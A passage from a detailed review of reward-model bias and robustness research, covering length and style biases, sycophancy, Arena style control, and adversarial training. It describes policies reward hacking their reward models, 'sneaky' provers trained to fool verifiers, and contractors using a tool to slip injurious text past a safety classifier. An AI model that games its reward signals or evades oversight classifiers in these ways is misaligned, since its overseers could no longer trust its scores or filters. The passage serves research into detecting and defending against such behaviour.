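Unlike RRM, Crome also gives the reward model knowledge from a stronger language model. To test this effect, the researchers replaced Gemini as the editor with Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model. Crome still beat RRM, but by 2.6 points on RewardBench instead of 5.3, and by 3.2 on reWordBench instead of 8.0. They conclude that the gains don't come from the editor's knowledge alone. That may be right, but at least half of the advantage disappeared with the weaker editor. Comparing Crome with a reward model trained on ordinary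 pairs labelled by Gemini, at the same cost, would separate the two explanations.

### Which pairs helped, and which responses Crome chose

Srivastava and colleagues also tried making tied pairs by editing answers. In one version, a language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content but kept the original style. In another, it paraphrased an answer. Every version with tied pairs did better than the quality edits alone. The unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, and the rewritten answers worked best on reWordBench, where the model trained on them scored 12.5% above RRM. The researchers still chose the unrelated questions, partly because rewriting an answer's style often changes its content too.

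In a best-of-n test, Gemma-2-9b-it generated n responses to each of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, each reward model chose one, and GPT-4 compared the choices. With 32 responses, Crome's choice beat the ordinary reward model's 45% of the time, lost 22% and tied the rest. With four responses, it won 28% and lost 14%. Excluding ties, Crome won about two-thirds of comparisons at both values of n, against both the ordinary model and RRM. Its lead in wins grew with n only because there were fewer ties, probably since the two reward models picked the same response less often. If Crome prevented reward hacking, its win rate excluding ties should have risen with n.

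The judge's instructions also favored Crome. GPT-4 was told to focus on content rather than style, formatting, length or politeness, and Crome trains the reward model to ignore much the same features. People without such instructions might have judged differently.

On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, a classifier checked how often the responses chosen by each reward model complied with harmful requests. With two responses to choose from, the compliance rate was 32% to 33% for all three models. With 32 responses, it rose least for Crome, to 39.4%, compared with 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for ordinary training. About 6% of each model's chosen responses to harmless prompts were refusals. Crome also chose correct answers more often on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

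### Separating length inside the reward model

ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues described in *ODIN* (2024), adds no training pairs. It gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. The model learns to predict human preferences from their sum, with an extra loss of

$$|\rho(r_Q,L)|-\rho(r_L,L),$$

where $r_Q$ and $r_L$ are the two outputs, $L$ is the response's length and $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. This pushes information about length into $r_L$ and out of $r_Q$. Another penalty keeps the two outputs from using the same internal features. After training, the developers throw the length output away and use only $r_Q$.

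Unlike RRM and Crome, ODIN was tested on human labels. The researchers trained it on about 22,000 pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs.

| Reward model | All test pairs | Preferred response is longer | Preferred response is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

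Overall agreement fell by 0.9 points. It fell by 4.4 points where people preferred the longer response and rose by 6.1 where they preferred the shorter one. By these figures, ODIN agrees better overall only if people prefer the shorter response in more than 42% of pairs. The share is about 40% for the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE, so the gains and losses there would nearly cancel out.

ODIN reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, but the accuracies in the table imply that it still picked the longer response in 73% of pairs. The ordinary model picked the longer response in 78% of pairs, and people did in 66%. Both results can hold because the correlation pools responses to different prompts. A reward model's scores can be unrelated to length across the whole set and still tend to be higher for the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

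Eight college students also compared responses of similar length from policies trained with ODIN and with an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. They preferred ODIN's responses at all three lengths tested. The study is small, with 60 prompts per comparison, but it is better evidence about human preference than any of the LLM-judged results for RRM and Crome.

### Length correction since ODIN

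Later work has mostly questioned ODIN's simple treatment of length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues model a curved relation between length and reward. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) adapt the correction instead of treating all length as bad. Kim, Oh and Lee return to constructed pairs in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, using them to separate content quality from wordiness.

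Length bias has proved hard to remove from reward models. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best method reduced the correlation between score and length only from 0.53 to 0.47. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a correction on data it had not been fitted to, and the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for one reward model.

A correction can also appear to remove length bias when it hasn't. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) adjust the scores after training in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied this method to five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution*, and the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favored shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the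 original length bias.

Lamparth and colleagues also argue that blocking one shortcut may lead a policy to learn another. They trained a small policy with a reward that penalized length, using four random seeds per penalty strength. At the highest strength, average response length fell from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. One likely reason for the penalty's effect is that pressure to be brief leads a policy to drop expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to score low anyway. The experiment used a crude penalty, not RRM or Crome, whose training may avoid the problem. But none of the 30 bias corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed was reported with enough measurements to rule it out.

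### Whether the discarded features are really irrelevant

RRM treats any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt as a distraction, but people value some of these features for good reasons. A clear sentence is better than a garbled one for almost any prompt, yet RRM labels two off-topic responses a tie even if one of them is garbled.

The problem is more serious for safety. If a prompt asks for help with a crime and both of its own responses comply, RRM's rule marks a borrowed polite refusal as worse than either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can favor unsafe responses or treat safe and unsafe ones as equal, and they suggest filtering the pairs with a safety model. The results don't clearly show this harm. Safety accuracy rose by 5 points in Liu and colleagues' main experiment, and the change ranged from −3 to +6 points in the Crome team's six comparisons.

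Crome uses Gemini to choose which features matter for each question, so format can count as a real quality when the user asks for it. In the global warming example, Gemini gave format and conciseness a quarter of the total weight, although the paper elsewhere lists length and formatting as features that don't determine quality. This weighting is sensible, since the user asked for a table. But it means that the distinction between content and surface features depends on a language model's judgment, and a language model also checked Gemini's lists and edits.

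## Five surface features tested against human judgments

The RRM and Crome teams decided, without asking people, which features of a response shouldn't count. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with human raters on length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which means flattering the user or agreeing too readily. They then retrained the reward models to rely less on each feature. Agreement with people rose clearly for jargon and vagueness, barely changed for length, and may have fallen slightly for structure and sycophancy.

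### Pairs that differ in one feature

To isolate one feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer with more of the feature, then rewrite the result with less of it. They compared only the two rewrites. Rewriting tends to change other things too, such as polish, and these side effects are more likely to cancel out when both responses are rewrites.

For example, one answer says exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The version with jargon uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis" instead.

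The isolation is imperfect. For length, GPT-4o had to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which amounts to padding. For vagueness, it had to touch on many aspects of a topic without detail, so the two versions contain different information. (For removing structure, the appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery, probably a copying error.)

The team tested each feature on 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

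Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most raters were crowd workers, but three of the authors judged the vagueness pairs because the questions required expertise. They knew the study's purpose, so their judgments are less independent.

The raters often disagreed. The study's agreement scores imply that all three chose the same response in about 57% of the vagueness pairs, 42% for structure, 32% for jargon, 22% for sycophancy and 16% for length. Three raters choosing at random would all pick the same response 25% of the time, or somewhat less often if they could also call a tie. The majority verdict on any single length or sycophancy pair is therefore very noisy, but the overall rates are more informative. Majorities chose the longer response in only 33.7% of the 89 length pairs that had a clear verdict, more than three standard errors below half.

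### Skew and miscalibration

If $y'_i$ is the response with more of the feature and $y_i$ the one with less, the skew is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the reward model scores $y'_i$ higher:

$$\text{skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y'_i)>r(x_i,y_i)\big].$$

The human skew is the share of pairs in which the majority of raters chose $y'_i$. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority chose different responses. A perfect model would have zero miscalibration, and its skew would equal the human skew.

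Suppose that, out of ten pairs, a reward model prefers the longer response in pairs 1 to 6, and people prefer it in pairs 1, 2 and 7. The model's skew is 60% and the human skew is 30%. They disagree on pairs 3 to 7, so miscalibration is 50%. Only the model preferred the longer response in pairs 3 to 6, and only people preferred it in pair 7.

Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the model chose the response with more of the feature, and $b$ the share in which only people did. The gap between the model's skew and the human skew is $a-b$, and miscalibration is $a+b$. When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the model matches the human skew exactly but can still disagree with people often.

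### What reward models and people chose

The team tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection. The table gives their average results. The approximate figures and limits were partly back-calculated from the study's averages and confidence intervals.

| Feature | Reward models chose more of it | People chose more of it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
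| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | about 42% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | just over 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | at most about 31% | just over 50% |
| Sycophancy | less often than people | up to 20 points more often than the models | 40.6% |

Average miscalibration was 39.4%. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so a strong preference for a format isn't necessarily a flaw. The reward models chose the more flattering response less often than people did.

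The result for jargon is worse than it looks from the two rates alone, because the models' scores gave almost no information about when people would accept technical language. The models and people chose jargon 47.5% and 20.9% of the time, so if their choices were unrelated, they would disagree on 48.5% of pairs. They actually disagreed slightly more often.

Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also tended to favor responses with more of these features and often disagreed with the human majority.

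### How much the training data explains

To find where these preferences come from, the researchers examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. The preferred responses tended to have more structure and more jargon than the rejected ones. This could explain much of the gap between reward models and people on jargon, because technical terms often come with detailed answers, and a reward model could learn to favor the terms themselves. On the controlled pairs, where the level of detail stayed roughly the same, people liked jargon less than the training data suggests.

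The explanation works less well for length and vagueness, whose association with preference was about the same in the training data as in the human judgments of the controlled pairs. In the study, length had a correlation of −0.09 with human preference and 0.67 with the models' preference. If preferred responses in the training data weren't generally longer, the labels alone don't explain why the models favor length.

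Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small patterns in their data. That's possible, since *From Lists to Emojis* found that less than 1% of biased data was enough to bias a reward model significantly. Combinations of features may matter too. Oprea and Bâra found that length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt each had a weak effect on predicted preference, but their interactions had a stronger one. A direct test would be to balance a feature in the training data, train a new reward model from scratch and see whether the skew disappears, but the study didn't do this.

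### Retraining on contrasting pairs

To correct a reward model's preference for a feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither response showed it. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, and the reward model learned to prefer the original chosen response. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena in which the feature was about as common as in the training data. They then continued training the existing reward models on this data.

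Changes in the table are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns, calculated from the formulas above, show the change in the share of pairs where only the model, or only people, chose the response with more of the feature.

| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration | Only the model chose it | Only people chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | −26.3 | +3.6 |
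| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | −21.4 | +4.4 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | −9.3 | +5.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | −2.1 | +5.9 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | −2.7 | +7.4 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. (The intervals may be too wide, because they ignore that both results come from the same pairs.)

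For every feature, the retrained models rejected more responses that people had preferred. This was clearest for length, where the models chose longer responses less often but became little better at predicting when people prefer them. Their skew fell from 60.1% to about 45%, more than halfway to the human figure. Miscalibration hardly changed, because new errors replaced nearly two-thirds of the ones that the training removed.

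Retraining overcorrected for structure and sycophancy. The models already chose lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, and retraining lowered both rates further. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, though either rise could be chance. The design made overcorrection likely because GPT-4o always added the feature to the worse response. Measuring the human skew first would have shown that these two features didn't need this correction.

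The average RewardBench score stayed essentially the same after training on any one feature. Training on a pool of 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness lowered the score by about 0.9% and reduced miscalibration by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, respectively. The small changes in score are reassuring because continued training on new pairs alone had reduced one of the REFORM study's reward models to chance accuracy, although the two studies used different training settings and tests.

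People judged the same pairs used to test the corrected models, so this is better evidence than the Adv-RM and REFORM studies provide for the failures they trained against. But GPT-4o made the training and test pairs with much the same rewriting instructions, so the gains may be smaller for jargon or vagueness that arises naturally. The researchers also didn't measure how well the corrected models agree with people on ordinary pairs.

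### How far length and formatting predict votes

People chose padded responses only a third of the time in this study, but voters on Chatbot Arena tend to choose longer ones. To measure this tendency, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group behind Chatbot Arena, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula that ranks the models. The probability that model $A$ beats model $B$ becomes

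$$\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\cdot z\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength and $z$ lists the style differences between the two responses. Each difference is divided by the sum, so responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 and responses of 500 and 520 tokens by only 0.02. LMSYS then put all the differences on a common scale. The table gives the fitted weights $\gamma$.

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
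|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit on this scale is a standard deviation, a response one standard deviation longer than the other wins 56% of votes when the two models are equally strong. Most of the apparent effect of lists disappears once the formula includes length, because responses with lists tend to be long.

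The two studies are compatible, because the longer of two natural responses often contains something useful, such as the steps of a calculation, while the longer response in a controlled pair mostly just has more words. Voters may therefore be rewarding extra content more than length, although the raters and questions also differed between the studies. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis can't separate the effects of content and length, and proposes randomized trials.

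Tone also matters. Arena, the organization that now runs the ranking, had a language model label the tone of each response. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask to be insulted as a joke.

Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, used length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and an LLM judge's quality scores to predict which response a person would pick. Its predictors were at most about 66% accurate, so these features leave much of people's choices unexplained. Differences in taste between raters probably account for part of the rest.

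### Evaluations that adjust for style

To correct its win rates for length, AlpacaEval 2 fits a formula to the LLM judge's choices, with a term for the difference in length, then calculates what the judge would have chosen if the lengths had been equal. The length term is

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{L_A-L_B}{\sigma_L}\right),$$

where $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The function levels off, so a huge difference counts little more than a large one. Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto (2024), who introduced the adjustment in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that it raised the rank correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. This was agreement with ordinary votes, which themselves favor length. The adjustment probably helped because the judge favored length even more than voters did.

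Adjusting the Arena ranking is different because the ranking measures the votes themselves. When LMSYS controlled for all four style features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The new ranking may be a better guide to substance, but its strength scores alone no longer predict raw votes as well. If two models have equal adjusted scores but one always writes responses a standard deviation longer, the scores predict a 50% win rate, but the model with longer responses wins 56% of votes.

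Arena still uses style control. When the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model from 2026 was missing from the adjusted text data, Arena staff added it. But the adjustment doesn't suit every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style has different effects there. In May 2026, Arena also began correcting some votes for bias towards the response on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that responded earlier in the conversation. A rival ranking, described in the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, also adjusts for how long a response takes to load.

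### When people prefer flattering or wrong answers

People sometimes prefer the answer that is worse in substance, contrary to style control's assumption that voters recognize substance and are merely distracted by style. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that responses matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and preference models also chose convincingly written sycophantic answers over correct ones a non-negligible share of the time.

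Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made the language models' evaluations much better, particularly on facts, but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations, possibly because the workers didn't know which claims were wrong.

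Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, describes a study with Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo in which assertive and complex wording skewed people's judgments of responses.

Developers can take advantage of such preferences. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the Arena ranking. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model dropped in the ranking when Arena controlled for tone and emojis as well as formatting.

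Whether people are wrong to prefer agreeable answers depends on what counts as sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, extend the term beyond agreement with a user's stated beliefs to include excessive protection of the user's self-image. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave GPT-4o a milder rewriting instruction, to validate the user's view without being over the top, so many raters may simply have preferred a friendly answer. Batzner et al. (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, point out that research on sycophancy generally doesn't test how people perceive it.

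### More accurate about quality, less agreement with votes

Because voters reward some things besides quality, a reward model can get better at judging quality and yet agree with them less. Suppose people vote on 100 pairs of responses. In 70 pairs, the better response is also more pleasing, and voters choose it 56 times. In the other 30, the worse response is more pleasing, and voters choose the worse one 18 times.

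A reward model that always picks the more pleasing response agrees with $56+18=74$ votes and picks the better response 70 times. A model that always picks the better response agrees with $56+12=68$ votes, so it is 30 points more accurate about quality but its agreement is 6 points lower.

Agreement falls because voters chose the pleasing response in more than half of the conflicts. If they had chosen it in only 10 of the 30, the second model would have agreed with 76 votes and the first with 66. Whether removing a feature's influence raises or lowers agreement therefore depends on how people vote when that feature conflicts with quality. Separately, removing a feature's influence can lower agreement even when every vote reflects quality, because the model loses a useful clue.

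The retraining results fit this pattern. People usually rejected jargon and vagueness, and agreement rose when the reward models favored them less. People liked lists and were more tolerant of flattery than the models were, and agreement seems to have fallen when the models favored these features less. The votes don't show whether this drop in agreement means the models got worse. The models may have improved by disagreeing with the raters if the flattering answers were worse, but they got worse if people had good reason to prefer a friendly tone or a clear list.

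A separate measure of quality can help. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with the share of a model's claims that are correct according to credible sources (*How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026). Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference and factuality scores. Like preference, factuality is an imperfect measure of quality, because a response that declines to give any information contains no false claims, but voters rightly dislike it.

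The choice of target also affects how developers use reward models. Arena's *Product Changelog* reports that in late July 2026 it began ranking models with reward models based on millions of its users' votes. A reward model that has learned voters' preference for length and enthusiasm predicts those votes more accurately than one that ignores it, but a policy trained with that reward model can exploit the same preference.

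## When people or answer keys label the adversarial responses

Most experiments so far have not checked whether the added responses were bad. Adv-RM inferred that they were bad because two reward models disagreed about them, and REFORM relied on the policy that wrote them. Other researchers have asked people to label the responses a search finds, or have chosen tasks where a program can compare the response with an answer key. Checked labels remove one source of error, but no one has yet shown that they make a reward model agree better with people's preferences on ordinary response pairs.

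### Contractors against an injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, for a story-writing model. The model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier estimated the probability that a character was injured in the new sentence, and the filter discarded the sentence if that probability exceeded a threshold. The classifier isn't a preference model, since it only scores one continuation on one fairly clear criterion.

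The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt with its continuation. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote snippets by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if the score was below 5% and they believed that it contained an injury.
- GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still passed.
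- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

Contractors also labelled the results, and many of the supposed failures turned out not to be failures.

| Attack | Snippets used in training | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
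| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The people who wrote snippets by hand were supposed to believe that each one contained an injury, but the labelers confirmed fewer than half. These figures probably leave out snippets labeled "Unsure", which the researchers treated as injurious in training. A later post by the team says 79% of the rewritten snippets were injurious, presumably counting the unsure ones. Even by that count, a method that assumed every successful attack was injurious would have mislabeled about a fifth of the rewritten snippets, and probably far more of the paraphrases.

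Adversarial training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a new failure. The table gives average minutes per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |

The snippets that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of the remaining failures were old ones that the training had missed.

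To test the classifier on ordinary data, the researchers collected 100,033 new snippets, of which people labelled 2,447 injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. The original rejected 25.5% of the harmless snippets, and the final one rejected 24.5%. These rates are high because the researchers set the threshold at about 0.2%, having found that such a strict filter barely affected the quality of the stories.

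Agreement with human labels therefore stayed about the same, but the test left almost no room for improvement. A classifier that misses two injuries on average in a sample of this size will miss none about 14% of the time by chance, so even a perfect score would not have proved that training helped.

### Redwood's reassessment

Four months later, Ziegler judged the project more harshly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). Adversarial training had not reduced how often the filter let through injuries in randomly sampled stories. After the paper came out, a colleague used the rewriting tool for about 40 minutes and produced a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

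Ziegler suggests several reasons. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so most wrote borderline cases. The classifier had seen few blatant failures of this kind. Contractors also found simple tricks and repeated them, but the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. More frequent retraining would have made old tricks useless and pushed the contractors towards new ones.

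He also suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier becoming warier of the style of snippets that contractors had tampered with, rather than getting better at spotting injuries. With the cut-off at 50% instead of 0.2%, the final classifier judged more than 99% of the held-out rewritten snippets harmless, although people had labelled about two-thirds of them injurious. Correct labels were evidently not enough, perhaps because the examples were too similar or because the classifier, with only 304 million parameters, was too small.

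### Retraining on the latest policy's responses

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had people label a policy's newest responses without anyone searching for failures. They had noticed that reward models become unreliable at high scores. In one experiment, they split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against one of them. Both models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model the policy was trained against gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's errors.

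To address this, the researchers collected human comparisons of high-scoring responses. Crowdworkers chatted with the current policy, which offered two responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful one. Roughly once a week for five weeks, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies from them, and had the workers chat with the new policies. This added 22,000 comparisons to the 96,000 on helpfulness from earlier models.

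The procedure resembles adversarial training because workers can reject responses that the reward model overrates, and the next reward model learns from their choices. If a response deserves its high score, workers prefer it to the alternative, so no one has to assume that it is bad.

It differs in that the policy gains as much from a good response with a high score as from a bad one. Suppose 5% of its responses exploit an error in the reward model. Only 9.5% of random pairs will then contain one such response and one honest one, or about 2,100 of the 22,000 comparisons. A search for failures would aim to have one in every pair. The workers also never see an error that the policy hasn't found. (In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful responses, but they were attacking the policy rather than the reward model.)

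The final reward model agreed with the workers on 74% of test pairs from the original model, 70% from best-of-n selection and 67% from the weekly policies. In a related test, accuracy fell as the researchers raised the minimum score that both responses in a pair had to exceed. Bai and colleagues give three possible reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contains fewer of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores.

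The lower accuracy on newer responses doesn't show that retraining failed, because responses that are closer in quality could explain the whole decline even if the reward model were equally good on both sets. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.05 points between two scores predicts 74% agreement, and a gap of 0.71 predicts 67%. Measuring the effect of retraining would require testing reward models trained with and without the new comparisons on the same pairs, and the paper doesn't report that result.

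It does compare policies under controlled conditions. One policy learned from a reward model trained on 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. Another learned from a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons, split equally among the original model, best-of-n selection and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data. This is good evidence that fresh, high-scoring responses make better training data, though some of the benefit may have come from the best-of-n responses rather than the weekly retraining.

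### Repeated retraining since 2025

Later work supports the idea that repeated retraining reduces reward hacking. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. Overoptimization tended to decline from round to round as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, but each round helped less than the one before. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable, but policies started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

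*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a method that updates the reward model and the policy continually as choices arrive. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The method also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and selects informative comparisons. Gleave and Irving had found no benefit from choosing comparisons by disagreement, so the new result suggests that how a method measures and uses uncertainty matters a lot. The result is about how well the policy performs for a given number of labels, not how well the reward model agrees with people.

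*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each retraining cycle, Meta collects recent conversations, has annotators compare alternative responses by how engaging they are, and trains new reward models before updating the policy. It also filters out pairs of responses that differ greatly in features such as length or number of emojis, so that the reward models don't learn to rely on those features.

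Meta publicly released and tested eight versions in week-long randomized trials, and seven increased user engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The trials measured real users' behavior on a large scale, but they compared whole chat models, whose other training data also changed. Engagement also differs from preference, since people may keep talking to a character for reasons other than the quality of its responses.

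### Provers that try to fool a verifier

In mathematics, an answer key can label adversarial responses with almost no effort. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution's final answer was right. The prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but they had to be correct when it played the "helpful" role and incorrect when it played the "sneaky" role.

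Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

In the sneaky role, an incorrect solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8, and a correct one with the same score loses 0.8. Any solution that scores below average loses 1.

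After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and all the later ones, using a form of the Bradley-Terry loss. They then tested it against newly trained attackers, some of which used reward formulas not used to train the verifier. The attackers generally needed more steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers about a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

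The game also gave evidence of the problem that Ziegler suspected. After the first round, a very small classifier could tell almost perfectly which role had written a solution, so a verifier could have learned to spot the sneaky style instead of the mistakes. By the last round, the classifier did little better than chance. Under another reward formula, which put being right or wrong ahead of being convincing, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart and the verifier's robustness did not improve steadily.

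Kirchner and colleagues also tried something closer to Anthropic's weekly retraining. The prover was assigned no role and was trained only to get a high score from the verifier, until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. Its solutions, labeled using the answer key, then helped train the next verifier. In later rounds the prover generally took longer to reach this point, but the verifiers only sometimes became more resistant to sneaky provers. This suggests that retraining on the output of a policy trained only for reward protects less broadly than training on deliberately wrong answers.

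### Whether people could check the solutions

The researchers wanted solutions that people could check as well as the verifier could. They collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. When a prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. People's accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds of the game until it matched their accuracy on the original prover's solutions. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the original, though fewer than the one trained only for correctness.

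In an earlier pilot, ten contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. Their accuracy on solutions from the prover trained only to get a high score did not change significantly. The pilot is weak evidence because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or grown tired.

Both experiments tested how well people could judge the prover's solutions, not whether the verifier's scores matched people's preferences. Contractors were instructed to be lenient about language and focus on the mathematics, which excludes much of what people care about when choosing between two responses.

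### Adversarial training for graders of reasoning steps

A process reward model grades each step of a solution instead of the whole response. These models are easy to exploit. In *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), policies trained on competition problems earned scores above 0.9 from step graders but got fewer than 4% of the answers right. Stylistic shortcuts accounted for 43% of the gain in reward, even though changing the style of existing solutions had moved the scores by less than 0.1.

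*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a grader against a generator that rewrites correct steps from reference solutions. The generator earns 1 point if its step is wrong and the grader accepts it, earns nothing if the grader catches the mistake, and loses 1 if the step is still correct. The grader earns 1 point for each right verdict and loses 1 for each wrong one. Half of its training examples are reference steps and half come from current and past generators.

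In one example, the solver must find the probability of rolling a 2. There is a 1/3 chance of using a die that lands on 2 with probability 1/3, and a 2/3 chance of using one that lands on 2 with probability 1/6, so the right answer is 2/9. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it averaged the two probabilities without weighting them and got 1/4, a mistake that is easier to overlook.

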